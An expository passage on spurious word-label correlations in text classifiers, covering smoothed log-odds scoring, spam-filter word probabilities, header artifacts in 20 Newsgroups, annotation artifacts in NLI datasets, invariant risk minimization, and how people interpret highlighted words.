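A word that occurs in only one text always has a P(y | word) of 1, the highest possible value, for that text's label. A word in 990 positive texts and 10 negative ones has a P(positive | word) of only 0.99, so it ranks below every word whose only occurrence is in a positive text. Gardner and colleagues point out that researchers who use PMI know this and add arbitrary frequency cutoffs.

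Monroe and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference in frequency filled the lists with "to", "the" and "and", because small random fluctuations in very common words produce large differences. Ranking by odds ratio filled them with rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby". "Bankruptcy" came near the top of the words that only Democrats used.

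"Bankruptcy" has a real connection to abortion because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy. A rare word's score is unreliable, but rarity doesn't show that the word's association is due to chance.

Their solution has two parts. The first is to add imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups, in proportion to how common the word is in a larger background collection. In Bayesian terms this is an informative Dirichlet prior, a statement of which word frequencies to expect before looking at the two groups. For groups A and B, the smoothed log-odds ratio of a word is

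δ = ln[(yA + a) / (nA + a₀ − yA − a)] − ln[(yB + a) / (nB + a₀ − yB − a)]

where yA and yB are the word's counts in the two groups, nA and nB are the total numbers of words, a is the number of imaginary occurrences of this word, and a₀ is the total for all words. The second part is to divide δ by its approximate standard error, which gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(yA + a) + 1/(yB + a)]

As an invented example, let each group contain 100,000 words, and let the prior add another 100,000 to each.

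| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Imaginary occurrences | Log-odds ratio without prior | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare word | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | infinite | 2.40 | 1.6 |
| topic word | 300 | 200 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| function word | 5,300 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.2 |

The rare word still has by far the largest δ, so smoothing alone would leave it at the top, but dividing by the standard error moves it to the bottom. The prior matters more for the function word, whose z-score would be 3.1 without the prior. Function words are about as common in the background collection as in the speeches, so the imaginary occurrences dilute the real ones. The topic word is much more common in these speeches than elsewhere, so the prior barely affects it. In the Senate data, the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top twenty with words like "alive",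 "infant" and "brutal".

Monroe and colleagues also tried a prior equivalent to an L1 penalty. On abortion, it left only a few words with clear partisan differences. On speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, it left only a handful of words with tiny effects, which is some reason to trust the method.

The z-score treats every occurrence of a word as independent, so thirty uses by one senator count as much as thirty uses by thirty senators. Among thousands of words, some will also pass any ordinary significance threshold by chance, so the analysis needs a correction for the number of tests. Finally, the score compares how two groups use a word without accounting for the other words in a classifier, so it would give no special rank to a suppressor such as "policy" in the refund example.

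### Why the top of the list exaggerates

Even when every word on a ranked list has a real effect, the list overstates the effects of the words at the top. Suppose 1,000 words each occur in 50 texts, and each has a true positive share of 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. By chance, about two of them will occur in at least 40 positive texts, for apparent odds of 4 or more. Those two will top the list, but in new texts their odds will be close to 1.5.

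Selecting features by their measured strength and then reporting that strength from the same data inflates it. Rare words are affected most, because the measured split of their occurrences between classes varies most from sample to sample. The direction of a top-ranked effect is often right even when its size is badly inflated, but a fair estimate of the size requires texts that were not used in the selection.

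### An early spam filter

These problems appeared early in practical spam filters. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate emails. For each word, the filter estimated the probability that an email containing that word was spam. It classified a new email by combining the probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from 0.5, treating each word as independent evidence.

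Before building the statistical filter, Graham had spent six months writing rules by hand. The filter found signs of spam that he had not thought of, such as "per", "FL" and "ff0000". The last is the HTML code for bright red, and it was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term because spammers liked coloured text. Deleting every feature that looked meaningless would have removed one of the filter's best indicators.

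A word found only in spam or only in legitimate mail had an estimated spam probability of 1 or 0, so Graham capped these values at 0.99 and 0.01. He gave words that the filter had never seen a probability of 0.4, and chose all three numbers by trial and error. The caps kept any single word from counting as infinite evidence, but they ignored how often the word had occurred. "Dalco", which occurred three times in spam, got the same 0.99 as a web-address fragment that occurred 1,223 times. In 2003 he raised the upper cap to 0.9999 for words with more than ten occurrences and 0.9998 for the rest. The fragment then scored higher than "dalco", but only by 0.0001.

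Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a smoother correction:

f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

Here p is the raw probability, n is the number of emails containing the word, x is the assumed probability for an unknown word, and s is the strength of that assumption. With Robinson's suggested starting values of s = 1 and x = 0.5, a word seen only in spam, whose raw probability is 1, gets 0.75 after one message, 0.92 after five, and 0.99 after fifty. Robinson reports that this correction consistently improved classification in tests.

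In one month, Graham's filter let through only 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. Such a result is weak evidence that the individual words it relies on are informative, as one of his own examples shows. A business proposal reached a combined spam probability of 0.9027, just above his threshold of 0.9. "Republic" counted strongly against it because the word often appeared in Nigerian scam emails. Graham wrote that such accidents tend to push in the right direction, and that this one was not entirely an accident because dubious proposals often involve countries with "republic" in their names. He called "enter", which had a spam probability of 0.91, a genuine miss because in spam it came mostly from unsubscribe instructions, while this message used it innocently.

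If "enter" is treated as a neutral word in Graham's calculation, the combined probability falls to 0.49, so the filter would not have caught this message without a word that Graham considered irrelevant to it. A correct verdict counts as a success for the filter whether or not every word that influenced it was relevant.

The filter can also err by blocking legitimate email. After it began to distinguish upper from lower case, it blocked an email from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals, because the capitals made the message look like a Nigerian scam. Graham notes that the earlier version would not have blocked it.

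Rare features also have little effect on overall accuracy. A word in 5 of 10,000 training texts will occur in about 5 of 10,000 test texts. Even if its weight made all five predictions wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate despite hundreds of accidental weights, as long as each affects few texts and their errors partly cancel. For the same reason, accidental weights on rare features seldom pass the removal test of Qu and colleagues.

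### Rare cues in fine-tuned language models

Many current classifiers are language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled texts for a particular task. Often there are only a few dozen of these texts, so even ordinary words appear in only a few of them. In a set of 16 positive and 16 negative texts, an uninformative word that appears in five texts has a 4.3 per cent chance of appearing under only one label. Among a few hundred such words, around a dozen would look like perfect cues by chance. Pretraining gives the model other evidence to use, which should reduce its dependence on these cues, but it does not remove them from the data.

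Neural networks can learn a cue that appears in very few training images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and found that the networks learned to associate the pattern with the class. For text, *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) reports that words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) and low frequency can act as shortcuts for language models. For example, a model may rely on the name "Nolan" although it does not determine the label. PMI can therefore rank uninformative words highly, and the paper's method exploits this by picking out such words and inserting them into texts to interfere with learning.

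Preventing a model from memorizing anything rare would make it less accurate. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) examined which training images a network had memorized and found a mixture of unusual but correct examples and outliers or mislabelled ones. Removing the memorized examples nevertheless reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The proposed explanation is that unusual examples have counterparts in the test data, which a network would misclassify if it ignored the unusual examples in training. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applies the same approach to text and also looks for the parts of a memorized text that matter most, which is closer to the question of whether a model has learned a single word as a cue.

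Some memorization can also be predicted before fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a separate classifier to identify, from the pretrained model alone, which texts a later fine-tuning run would memorize. In most cases the classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.9, meaning it ranked a memorized text above a non-memorized one at least 90 per cent of the time. Someone preparing a small dataset could inspect or remove the flagged texts before training. But the study concerns texts that a model can reproduce word for word, and a model may learn to associate "Tuesday" with praise without being able to reproduce any of the five reviews.

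## Patterns created by the way a dataset was collected

With enough new reviews, the weight of an uninformative word like "Tuesday" would shrink towards zero, because its chance link to the label would not recur. More data from the same source does not help when a word's link to the label comes from the way someone gathered or labelled the texts. This kind of dataset artifact recurs in every batch from that source, including the test set.

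### Message headers in 20 Newsgroups

20 Newsgroups is a collection of about 18,000 posts from twenty internet discussion groups, and the task is to tell which group a post came from. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained on single words to separate posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the held-out posts, but some of the words behind its predictions were "posting", "host" and "re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group, which is too uneven a split to be chance for such a common word.

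"Posting" and "host" come from message headers, the lines of technical information at the top of each post. The "NNTP-Posting-Host" line identifies the computer that the author used. It probably marks atheism because posts to the Christian group went through a moderator at Rutgers University, which changed their headers. The weights in ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library, fit this explanation. In a four-group version of the task, "rutgers" has a weight of +1.19 for the Christian group, ahead of "church" at +1.02, while "host" has −1.24 and "nntp" −1.18. For the atheism group, "mathew" and "keith" rank above "atheism".

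Held-out posts have the same headers, so testing on them can't reveal the problem. This is true even of the standard split, which is stricter than a random one because all the test posts are later than the training posts. As scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* points out, many of the informative features are the names and email addresses of people who were posting at the time. Those people kept posting after the cut-off date.

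Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects as a test set without these clues. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspicious features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on held-out posts would favor the one that was less accurate on the web pages. The headers do not explain the whole 37-point drop, since web pages differ from posts in many other ways and the cleaned classifier also lost 20 points. Comparing the two classifiers on the web pages gives better evidence. There, removing features that had helped on the posts raised accuracy by almost 12 points.

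A lower test score can thus be a sign of progress. In scikit-learn's example, removing headers, signatures and quoted text from the test posts lowered a simple classifier's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.77. The ELI5 tutorial reports a smaller fall in accuracy, from 0.891 to 0.852, after removing headers and footers and retraining. The tutorial adds that keeping related posts on the same side of the train/test split would have revealed the problem in the scores. However, this requires guessing which posts are related and how.

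Intuition worked well in this case. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers with no training in machine learning to mark words that the classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Recognizing a topic is an emulation task, so we can trust people's sense that "host" is irrelevant to religion. But the same crowdworkers would probably have deleted "ff0000" from Graham's spam filter, even though it was one of the best indicators of spam.

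### Sentences written to order

In 20 Newsgroups, the artifact came mostly from computers and a few frequent posters, but ordinary writing can also produce one, as it did in natural language inference. In this task, a classifier sees two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, the best-known dataset, crowdworkers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

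In natural language inference, the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should give little information about it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

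Single words predict many of the labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports 1,747 occurrences of "sleeping" in the hypotheses of a third of SNLI, 84 per cent of them in contradictions, and 592 of "nobody", 93 per cent of them in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers had found quick ways to write what the task required. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity a caption describes. "Cat" also predicts contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, workers added a detail ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. To write one that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

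The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They gave an example in which the premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence described puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

Datasets built in other ways contain clues too. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, examined ten datasets and found that a classifier that saw only the hypotheses beat always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest, relative to that baseline, on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written. But on one generated automatically from older annotations, the classifier reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, above the best published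 result for systems that saw both sentences (80.6 per cent).

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar patterns in a medical dataset annotated by physicians, which suggests that careless crowdworkers are not to blame. The physicians' contradictions tended to negate the premise or state that the patient was in good health. Hypotheses written by language models contain even stronger clues. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. These classifiers reached between 86 and 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for the human sentences. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The three language models are now several generations old, and newer ones may vary their sentences more.

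In that study, a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses correctly classified 88 per cent of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 per cent of new human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses contained the same clues because people and model had followed the same instructions. New data can expose an artifact only if they are collected in a way that changes whatever caused it.

Removing the offending examples after collection creates other problems. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will occur mostly in the other two classes and become a clue for those. The deleted examples are also correct, and a model can learn useful facts from some of them, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggest balancing such words across the labels, or changing the instructions so that workers use a wider range of strategies.

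### Why more data makes the pattern clearer

Gardner and colleagues describe this kind of bias with a simple model. It assumes a task with two labels and a feature, such as a word, that does not help predict the label. An annotator thinks of an example at random. If the example combines the feature with label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Every example that is not rejected goes into the dataset.

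Let f be the probability that a randomly chosen example contains the feature. It contains the feature and has label 1 with probability f/2, and the annotator always keeps it. It contains the feature and has label 0 with the same probability, but the annotator keeps only a share 1 − r of these. After a rejection the process starts again from the beginning, which doesn't affect the proportions. In the finished dataset, therefore,

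P(label 1 | feature) = (f/2) / [f/2 + (1 − r) × f/2] = 1 / (2 − r)

The probability is one half without rejection (r = 0) and 1 if the annotator rejects every such example (r = 1). The frequency f cancels out, so the skew doesn't depend on how common the word is. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the result resembles what many different biases produce, not that people really work this way.

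Suppose that r is 0.1, so the annotator rejects one in ten of the examples that combine the feature with label 0. The probability of label 1 given the feature is then 1/1.9, or about 0.526. To test whether an observed share p differs from one half, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of times the feature occurs. If p equals its expected value, z is √n × r / (2 − r).

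| Occurrences | Shift caused by the bias | Typical shift by chance | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points | 5.0 points | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 points | 0.5 points | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 points | 0.2 points | 16.6 |

This bias is indistinguishable from chance at 100 occurrences but unmistakable at 10,000. For an uninformative word with no bias, the share of occurrences in either class approaches one half as the data grow, and the z-score usually stays between −2 and 2 however often the word occurs. Collecting more data from the same source therefore removes overfitting artifacts but makes dataset artifacts more statistically significant.

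Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, with a baseline of one third because there are three labels. They used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. A word then needs a z-score of about 5 to be significant. If a word occurs 100 times, roughly 57 per cent of them must have the same label, but if it occurs 10,000 times, 36 per cent is enough.

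A very large number of words passed. Many were common words with only a slight imbalance between classes. Ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss these because it ignores frequency once a word is above the cutoff. The words with the highest z-scores for the neutral class were "for" and "to", which makes sense if workers often added a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". For entailment it was "there", the first word of the example in the instructions. In the counts by Proebsting and Poliak, "nobody" is less evenly spread across the classes than "sleeping", but the same formula gives "sleeping" a z-score of about 45 and "nobody" about 31, because "sleeping" occurs three times as often.

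To test whether trained models had learned these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave a language model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as its whole input, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis. For each label, they compared the average probability the model gave that label for the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The average was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The direction of these differences fits the theory, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, and testing whether a model relies on a word in real sentences requires edited texts.

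Hiring more annotators helps with patterns that come from individual workers' habits. If one worker overuses "cat" in contradictions and another overuses it in entailments, the two habits cancel out. More annotators don't help with habits that all the workers share, for instance because they read the same example.

A more basic limitation is that the test counts every lasting departure from an even split as a fault in the data. If "problems" occurs more often in positive reviews because of how customers write, its z-score will grow with the square root of the sample size, just as it would for an artifact. The test can separate lasting patterns from chance, but it can't separate a genuine pattern from a dataset artifact unless there is some reason to think that unbiased data would show an even split.

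### What makes a correlation "spurious"

Gardner and colleagues make the controversial argument that all language understanding tasks should be treated as "competency problems", meaning tasks in which no single feature carries any information about the label. In their view, the meaning of a sentence comes from how its parts combine, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

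They accept that the word is useful to anyone who just wants to classify film reviews accurately. Their claim is about what a test of language understanding should reward, and it is reasonable on those terms. But it treats "amazing" and "problems" alike, and would do so even if "problems" predicted negative reviews as people expect. It doesn't help an analyst who wants to know which weights will still be right on next year's reviews.

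Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that these correlations are not all alike, and proposes asking whether the label would change if someone changed the word. His toy example uses sentences like "the pizza was delicious", which consist of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80 per cent of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but the label is causally invariant to the food, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any given sentence.

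A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without predicting it. Suppose that half of all positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disgusting", while negative sentences are split evenly between "was disgusting" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" are then each equally common in both classes, so neither predicts the class by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. Real writers use negation much less often. If only one sentence in ten contains a negation, 90 per cent of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and this correlation can arise without biased annotators.

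Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be correlated with the label, so a correlation alone is not a reason for concern. A correlation is harmful when changing the word would not change the label. Identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task that cannot be computed from the dataset, for example, that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in it.

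By Eisenstein's standard, "amazing" is acceptable, since replacing it with "boring" usually turns praise into criticism. "Problems" is also acceptable, since replacing it with "benefits" in "without any problems" removes the praise. But its positive weight depends on customers denying problems often enough to outweigh the complaints, and Eisenstein argues that such frequencies are more likely than word meanings to change between domains. The association of "problems" with positive reviews is therefore partly causal but more fragile than that of "amazing".

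Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classify features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. "Spielberg" in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" scores low on both, which makes it irrelevant. A negation word in an inference task is rarely sufficient, but it is often necessary, because a reader can't tell whether "the differential will … grow" contradicts the premise without knowing whether the gap contains "not".

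Joshi and colleagues also count features of the second kind as spurious, because they don't settle the label by themselves, but they reject the idea that a model should ignore them. In one experiment, they erased features from a language model's internal representations. Erasing "!!", which they had attached to neutral examples, hardly affected accuracy, whereas erasing the word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered it sharply. In SNLI, "nobody" often does create a contradiction, but the workers also overused it for that purpose. Deleting it from the vocabulary would remove part of the meaning along with the artifact.

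Under this scheme, "amazing" scores well on both counts, though "hardly amazing" shows that it is never fully sufficient. "Problems" scores badly as a sign of a positive review. Adding it to a complaint would almost never produce praise, and replacing it in "works without any problems" with many other words would leave the praise intact. The phrase "without any problems" would score much higher on sufficiency. The low score for the single word therefore reflects a poor choice of feature, and does not show that the pattern Qu and colleagues found is an accident of how the data was collected.

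These accounts disagree about "problems" because they address different questions. One is whether a word's meaning makes a review positive, and the other is whether people write in a way that will keep the word predictive of positive reviews. The second question matters more for separating genuine patterns from dataset artifacts, and Eisenstein's point about domain knowledge applies directly to it.

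### Looking for features that stay stable

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to answer the question about stability during training. It requires data from at least two environments, meaning sources or conditions in which the unwanted correlations differ in strength. Ordinary training pools all the data and minimizes the average error. IRM looks for a model that could not be improved in any single environment by making its predictions uniformly more or less confident. In its usual form, it minimizes

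sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope of the error)²]

The slope measures how fast the error in that environment would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a word agrees with the label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in another, its best weight as the only feature is 0.85 in the first and 2.20 in the second. Any weight between these values is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, so both slopes differ from zero and the penalty applies, whereas a weight of zero avoids the penalty.

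Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the method's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They compared three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated features.** The label determines the shortcut. The researchers inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text, chosen to agree with the label 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other.
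- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word matched the hidden variable 99 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other.
- **Selection bias.** Nothing is inserted, but the sample favours certain combinations. For example, 70 or 90 per cent of the selected film descriptions were either long romances or short thrillers.

The test data completely reversed each association, so a model that had learned the shortcut would make systematic errors. The experiments used three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film descriptions), which gave nine combinations, and trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

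IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film descriptions with inserted words, where ordinary training was right 14.7 per cent of the time and IRM 72.8 per cent. On data where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, the same trade-off as with the cleaned newsgroup classifier.

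The result for confounding is less secure than the other two. An appendix reports a search over penalty strengths in which ordinary training was more accurate than every version of IRM in all twelve confounding settings, yet the paper's text describes IRM as consistently better. IRM's gains for label-generated features and selection bias were large in both sets of results, at least after the researchers added noise to the labels.

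Grunenwald and colleagues also tried more realistic shortcuts. In a collection of short biographies, they paired professions such as physician and nurse, and selected training samples in which 99 or 80 per cent of the people had the gender typical of their profession, while nobody in the test data did. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43 per cent with ordinary training to 79 per cent with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8 to 47 per cent, still slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

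Names were harder to deal with. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mainly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mainly into negative ones. When they swapped the names in the test reviews, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model fell from 76 per cent on unaltered reviews to 57 per cent. With a strong penalty, the accuracy of the IRM model fell only from 72 to 67 per cent, but it was less accurate than the ordinary model on the unaltered reviews. Part of its apparent stability was misleading, because the IRM model had learned to treat Sandler's name as a mild sign of praise, so inserting the name into positive reviews made the model slightly more accurate.

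All of these environments were built so that only the shortcut varied. When the two environments have the same correlation, the method has no difference to detect and works like ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier studies in which IRM had little or no benefit with naturally occurring environments, such as different genres of text. Splitting SNLI at random would not help either, because the same instructions shaped every part of it.

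A feature's instability is also weak evidence that it is an artifact. The weight of "minutes" has opposite signs for car products and pet products. If an analyst used these two categories as the environments, IRM would push that weight towards zero, just as it would for an inserted "moon". That makes sense for a classifier that must handle any kind of product, but it would hide a real pattern from someone who wants to learn how customers write.

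## Reading a word in context, and what people conclude from it

To find out why the weight of "minutes" has opposite signs for car and pet products, an analyst has to read reviews that contain the word. Qu and colleagues built three tools for this and tested them with 300 people. Other researchers have studied how people interpret highlighted words shown without explanation. People are good at finding reasons for a word's weight, probably even when none exist.

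### Three ways to inspect a word

The quickest check is the label distribution, the share of positive and negative texts among the training texts that contain the word. Qu and colleagues showed it as a pie chart. The distribution reveals a suppressor such as "policy", whose balance between the classes doesn't match its weight. But a pie chart looks the same for 5 reviews as for 5,000, so the analyst also needs the counts. The chart also doesn't show why one class is more common.

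The second tool showed the word in context by listing 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it, drawn at random from the training data. Equal numbers make the two uses easy to compare, but readers can't tell from them which class the word appears in more often. A sample this small can also omit a phrase entirely. A phrase found in 5 per cent of the positive reviews with the word has a 28 per cent chance of not appearing among the 25.

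Reading a word in context works best when the artifact is visible in individual texts. Anyone who looked up "posting" in the atheism posts of 20 Newsgroups would probably have seen the same header line repeatedly. If a rare word appears in only five reviews, reading them may reveal that one customer wrote them all. But the SNLI sentences that contain "sleeping" look ordinary, because the workers' habit is visible only in the counts.

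The third tool searches for recurring phrases, which Qu and colleagues call contextual patterns. For a given word and class, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take every training review of that class that contains the word.
2. In each review, build longer and longer phrases around the word by adding its neighbours, up to five on each side.
3. Have BART, the zero-shot model that also supplied the expectation scores, estimate how likely each phrase is to express the class. Keep the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. If none does, the review contributes nothing.
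4. From all the phrases kept, select the most frequent.
5. Add more phrases one at a time, favouring those that are frequent but differ in meaning from the ones already selected. A second language model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists measures how similar the phrases are.

Suppose a five-star review contains "used it all winter without any problems so far". On their own, "problems" and "any problems" sound negative, but "without any problems" would probably pass the threshold. The algorithm would then keep those three words and ignore the rest. Unlike most longer phrases, which would be unique, short ones recur across many reviews. The interface displayed up to five patterns per class, with three sample reviews for each.

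A drawback of the third step is that it keeps only phrases that already sound like the class. A phrase can include up to five words on either side of the word being examined, so there are as many as 36 phrases for each occurrence, counting the word by itself. In a five-star review, many of these will include some praise, so the algorithm can find positive-sounding phrases for almost any word that occurs in enough positive reviews. It also cannot detect omissions, such as pleased customers not mentioning that a part fits. The phrases include stop words, which the classifier never received, so they are better evidence of how reviewers write than of what the classifier used.

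### Testing the tools on 300 people

Qu and colleagues divided their participants into six groups of 50. One group had no tools, three had one tool each, and two had the distribution and either examples or patterns. Each participant judged four puzzling words, two with positive weights and two with negative weights. For each word, they marked its sentiment on a slider with no midpoint, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The researchers counted the last answer as correct only if it was "yes" and the participant had got the sentiment right.

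Participants without tools named the right sentiment half the time and got both answers right 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as guessing. The table shows where each group did significantly better than that baseline.

| Tools | Sentiment | Sentiment and evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| distribution | yes | yes | no |
| examples | no | yes | yes |
| patterns | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
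| examples and distribution | yes | yes | no |
| patterns and distribution | yes | yes | yes |

The distribution unsurprisingly helped people answer the sentiment question, since it more or less shows the answer. It did not help them describe how reviewers use the word. People who had only the pie chart also did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no tools did. Qu and colleagues warn that figures like these can lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why.

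Examples alone slowed people down without significantly improving their sentiment judgments, probably because the equal numbers hid the balance. The group still improved on the combined measure, most likely because seeing the word in real reviews led more of them to answer "yes" to the question about evidence.

The two combinations did best overall. Both improved the two judgments and participants' ratings of the system, and the combination of patterns and the distribution also helped people list valid situations. But the researchers compared each group only with the baseline, so the ranking of the tools is less certain than their advantage over having no tool. No tool increased participants' confidence, which stayed close to "moderately confident" on average.

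The measure of valid situations shows only whether people can plausibly connect a word to a sentiment, even the wrong one. A situation counted as valid if it concerned product reviews, contained the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, whether or not that sentiment was correct. For example, someone who took "problems" for a sign of a negative review and wrote "I had problems with the zip" would have passed. Of the 3,447 situations, 3,030 were just examples of the word in use. Only 56 considered what a reviewer implies by mentioning something at all, the reasoning that explains "fit".

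### Highlighted words without an explanation

Unlike these tools, most systems only colour the important words in a text and leave the interpretation to the reader. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read such colours. They randomly coloured the words in 150 sentences from online reviews, as if to show how much each word had influenced a sentiment classifier. Fifty crowdworkers then rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

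Colour intensity had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which suggests that they mixed their own view of a word's importance with the importance shown on the screen. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Another gave a 7 to the word "it" at the end of "took care of it", having decided that the AI must be judging the word by itself.

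Qu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people make up explanations for highlighted words. The comment about "it" is an example, but the experiment mainly measured ratings, which support the narrower conclusion that people's perception of a word's importance is distorted. Word length affected the ratings in all three of Schuff and colleagues' studies, including one that used importance scores from a real model, but the effect of a word's sentiment did not reappear with the real scores. A follow-up with 100 crowdworkers, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the words next to a highlighted word also change how important it seems.

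Interviews give more direct evidence that people invent reasons. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, gave eight people four genuine and four fake reviews of Chicago hotels, with a classifier's predictions and its most predictive words highlighted. All eight found the highlighted words confusing. One "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". They guessed at the reasons anyway, and their guesses differed from person to person. When guessing failed, they either ignored the highlights or settled on an improvised explanation with no basis in the model.

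In another phase of the same study, each highlighted word came with a machine-written explanation. All eight participants then reasoned about writing habits instead of single words. Seven accepted the explanations that agreed with their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected those that did not. Qu, Guo and Wang describe this as calibrated trust, which seems too generous. Trust is calibrated if it follows the quality of the explanation, and people who are bad at detecting fake reviews have little reason to judge explanations by their own ideas.

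Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, built that kind of agreement into the explanations. They interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's decisions in those terms. Another 166 people compared the written reasons with highlighted words on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured the written reasons. Average scores on six measures ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Many participants found the highlights confusing or arbitrary.

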